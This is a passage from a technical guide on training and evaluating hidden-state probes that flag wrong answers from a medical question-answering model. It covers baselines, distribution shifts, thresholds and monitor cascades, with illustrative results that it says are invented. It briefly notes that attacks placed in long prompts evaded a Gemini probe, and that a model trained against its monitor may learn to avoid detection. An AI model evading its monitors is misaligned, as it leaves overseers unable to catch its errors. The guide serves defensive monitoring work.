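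The company probably doesn't need all 50,000. Srey and colleagues got useful probes from a few hundred labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with weapons, reports that a probe trained on about a quarter of the data did not improve with more. Yes-or-no labels also worked about as well as probabilities from a larger classifier, so a developer can try simple labels before getting finely graded ones.

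A reasonable start is to sample ten answers to each of 5,000 questions, spread over all the specialities. With the same number of samples, the company could instead draw one extra answer for each of the 50,000 questions and label whether it agrees with the original. That label is much noisier for each question but covers ten times as many questions. The company can train a monitor on each label and keep the monitor that finds more errors among graded answers.

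What the company saves also affects what it can test later. Saving every layer at up to 96 tokens, as Salehmohamed and colleagues did, takes about 25 megabytes per answer, or 1.3 terabytes for 50,000 answers. Saving only each layer's average across tokens takes about 13 gigabytes for the same answers and still lets the company compare layers.

### Compare the probe with simpler detectors

A probe is only worth using if it beats detectors that ignore the hidden states. The company therefore trains one baseline on speciality, question type and answer length, and another on the full text of the question and answer. The evidence for this step is firm, since several teams have found shortcuts in different datasets, and on RAGTruth a rule that used only the task type matched published detectors.

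*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that 46% of the papers it surveyed on probe robustness left out strong untrained baselines and 61% left out strong trained ones. It recommends including, as baselines, an untrained score based on token probabilities and a small neural network that reads a middle layer.

Keyword search is too weak a baseline for a trained probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. A trained probe that only beats keyword search may therefore not be worth the labelling effort.

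Reading the highest-scoring examples can also expose a shortcut. Goodfire looked up the internet texts that most strongly activated its signal for cheating. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Both fit the intended concept, although neither resembles the code examples used to find the signal. If the company's highest-scoring answers were nearly all about children's doses, the probe might be detecting the topic. This check is informal, and a sensible-looking list doesn't rule out a shortcut.

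### Score the probe where the labels disagree

The company then asks the model whether each graded answer is correct. Suppose it has set aside 600 graded answers for testing, with these results:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 430 | 20 |
| Answer is wrong | 90 | 60 |

The most useful score is the AUROC for separating the 90 endorsed errors from the 430 endorsed right answers. The 20 rejected right answers are too few for a reliable score. Even the AUROC on endorsed answers has a standard error of about 0.03, so it can detect only fairly large differences between probes.

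To get more of these errors, clinicians could grade another 300 answers that the model endorses and gives consistently. If about 17% are wrong, as in the table, this would add roughly 50 endorsed errors. The company must keep these answers out of its estimate of the overall error rate, because it did not choose them at random.

The evidence that correctness probes can follow the model's verdict is moderately strong. Lu's result agrees with studies that used other methods. But Lu did not test logistic probes, so the size of the problem for a logistic probe on medical answers is unknown.

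### Test on near and far shifts

Probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. This is among the best-established findings about them, but the size of the loss varies so much that published figures can't replace a test on the monitor's own task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that 54% of the papers it surveyed tested only one type of shift in the data. It recommends testing both a small shift, such as a new dataset after training on a mixture of datasets, and a large one, such as a new task.

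Testing a monitor only on prompts like its training data can miss large failures. In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short harmful request hardly changes the average. Another probe used learned weights to average over every ten neighbouring tokens and took the highest result. It missed only 3% of the long attacks without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

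For the near test, the company leaves out one speciality at a time. The correctness probe trains on graded answers from the other specialities. The entropy probe may also train on ungraded questions from the left-out speciality, because the company would have those in practice. The company can test on all 2,000 graded answers, since the correctness probe never trains on the speciality it is tested on. The company must keep the graded questions, and close copies of them, out of the entropy probe's training data.

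For the far test, the company has clinicians grade 300 answers to several-page letters from patients. The company trains neither probe on letters. With 90 wrong answers among the 300, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04.

### Set thresholds with external labels

Whichever label it trains the monitor on, the company scores the monitor against clinicians' grades. Entropy is by definition low when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so scoring the monitor on entropy would hide those errors.

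The company could split the 2,000 graded answers into 1,000 to train the correctness probe, 400 to combine scores and set thresholds, and 600 for the final test. With 150 wrong answers among the 600, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025. The company can compare two probes somewhat more precisely by scoring both on the same answers, then repeatedly resampling those answers and recalculating the difference in AUROC.

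The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a wrong answer is k times as bad as reviewing a right one, the company should flag an answer when its probability p of being wrong satisfies kp > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (k + 1). With k = 4, the threshold is 0.2. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and it may flag more answers than reviewers have time to check.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's team instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The team also used different kinds of data for setting thresholds and for the final test. For example, the ordinary prompts used to set thresholds were unrelated to coding, while those in the final test were all about coding. This gives a more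 realistic estimate of how well a threshold will work in deployment than splitting one dataset at random.

Phillips and colleagues found that a threshold can miss its target on new questions even without a deliberate shift in the data. The company should therefore report the actual error rate among unflagged test answers as well as the AUROC.

### Combine signals and choose a fallback

Where confident errors matter, the company should try combining both probes, though the evidence for this is mixed. Phillips and colleagues found that the combination gained little in AUROC over the better single probe, but adding a correctness signal lowered the floor on the error rate in one medical case. The company should fit the combination on the 400 answers that neither probe was trained on.

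Production systems often combine a probe with a language model. In Google's tests, sending the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's output was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why averaging the two worked well. They chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, so the reported gain may be slightly too large. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also puts probes first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

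These cascades help only if the second detector has information the probe lacks. In the company's case, a second language model without access to medical sources may share the first model's misconceptions, so the reviewer should be able to consult guidelines.

The fallback for unfamiliar inputs should be a signal that needs no training. ProbeDrift's fallback, sequence probability, failed on long answers. So if the model's replies to patients' letters are long, the company should test sampled entropy instead, or send all of those replies to clinicians.

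### Results that would decide the choice

Suppose the company trains an entropy probe on 5,000 ungraded questions and a correctness probe on 1,000 graded answers. These sizes favour the entropy label, but they reflect what the company can afford. The invented AUROCs for detecting wrong answers are:

| Detector | Familiar questions | Endorsed answers only | Left-out specialities | Patients' letters |
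|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Entropy probe | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Correctness probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Both probes | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Sampled entropy | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

With these results, the company should use both probes for ordinary questions. The correctness probe scores much higher on endorsed answers, so without it the company would miss more of the confident errors. The entropy probe's advantage of 0.02 on left-out specialities is too small to matter by itself, but adding it to the correctness probe raises the score on those specialities from 0.70 to 0.75. Neither probe is good enough for letters, so for those the company should use sampling or have a clinician read every reply.

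Other results would lead to different choices:

- If the correctness probe did as well as the combination in every column, the company could drop the entropy probe and stop paying for samples.
- If the correctness probe fell to 0.58 on left-out specialities while the entropy probe stayed at 0.72, shortcuts would be the likely cause. The company should rely on entropy there until it has grades from more specialities. The toy model suggests that an internal label wins only after a shortcut has lost much of its strength, so a small drop wouldn't justify this.
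- If both probes scored about 0.5 on endorsed answers, neither label would help with confident errors. The company would need an outside check, such as comparing answers with a drug database.
- If the text-only baseline matched both probes everywhere, the hidden states would add nothing, and the company could use the baseline.

In the closest published test, which used medical exam questions, Phillips and colleagues found that correctness probes beat entropy probes on average, but sampled entropy beat both. Their models were wrong far more often than the company's, so the company could get quite different results.

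### Recheck the monitor when the model changes

An entropy label describes how one version of a model answers, so the company should recompute it after every update. Liu's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that the label can change a lot between versions. Realigning the hidden states can repair a stale probe, but an entropy probe repaired this way was still trained on the old model's uncertainty.

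Clinicians' grades also go out of date, because they apply to the old model's answers. If the clinicians write down the right answer when they grade, the company can later use a language model to compare new answers with it. Training a model against its monitor can also change what the monitor's score means, because the model may learn to avoid detection without changing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

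Before a new version of the monitor takes over, the company can run it silently on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with a probe and a second classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Such a trial measures how often the monitor raises an alarm, but not how many errors it misses.

To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, clinicians have to grade some of the answers it did not flag. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks, along with recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If clinicians grade 100 randomly chosen unflagged answers each month and find 10 errors, the estimated error rate among unflagged answers is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. After six months at the same rate, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. A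 slow decline in the monitor's performance would therefore take months to detect, while a sudden failure could show up in the first sample.
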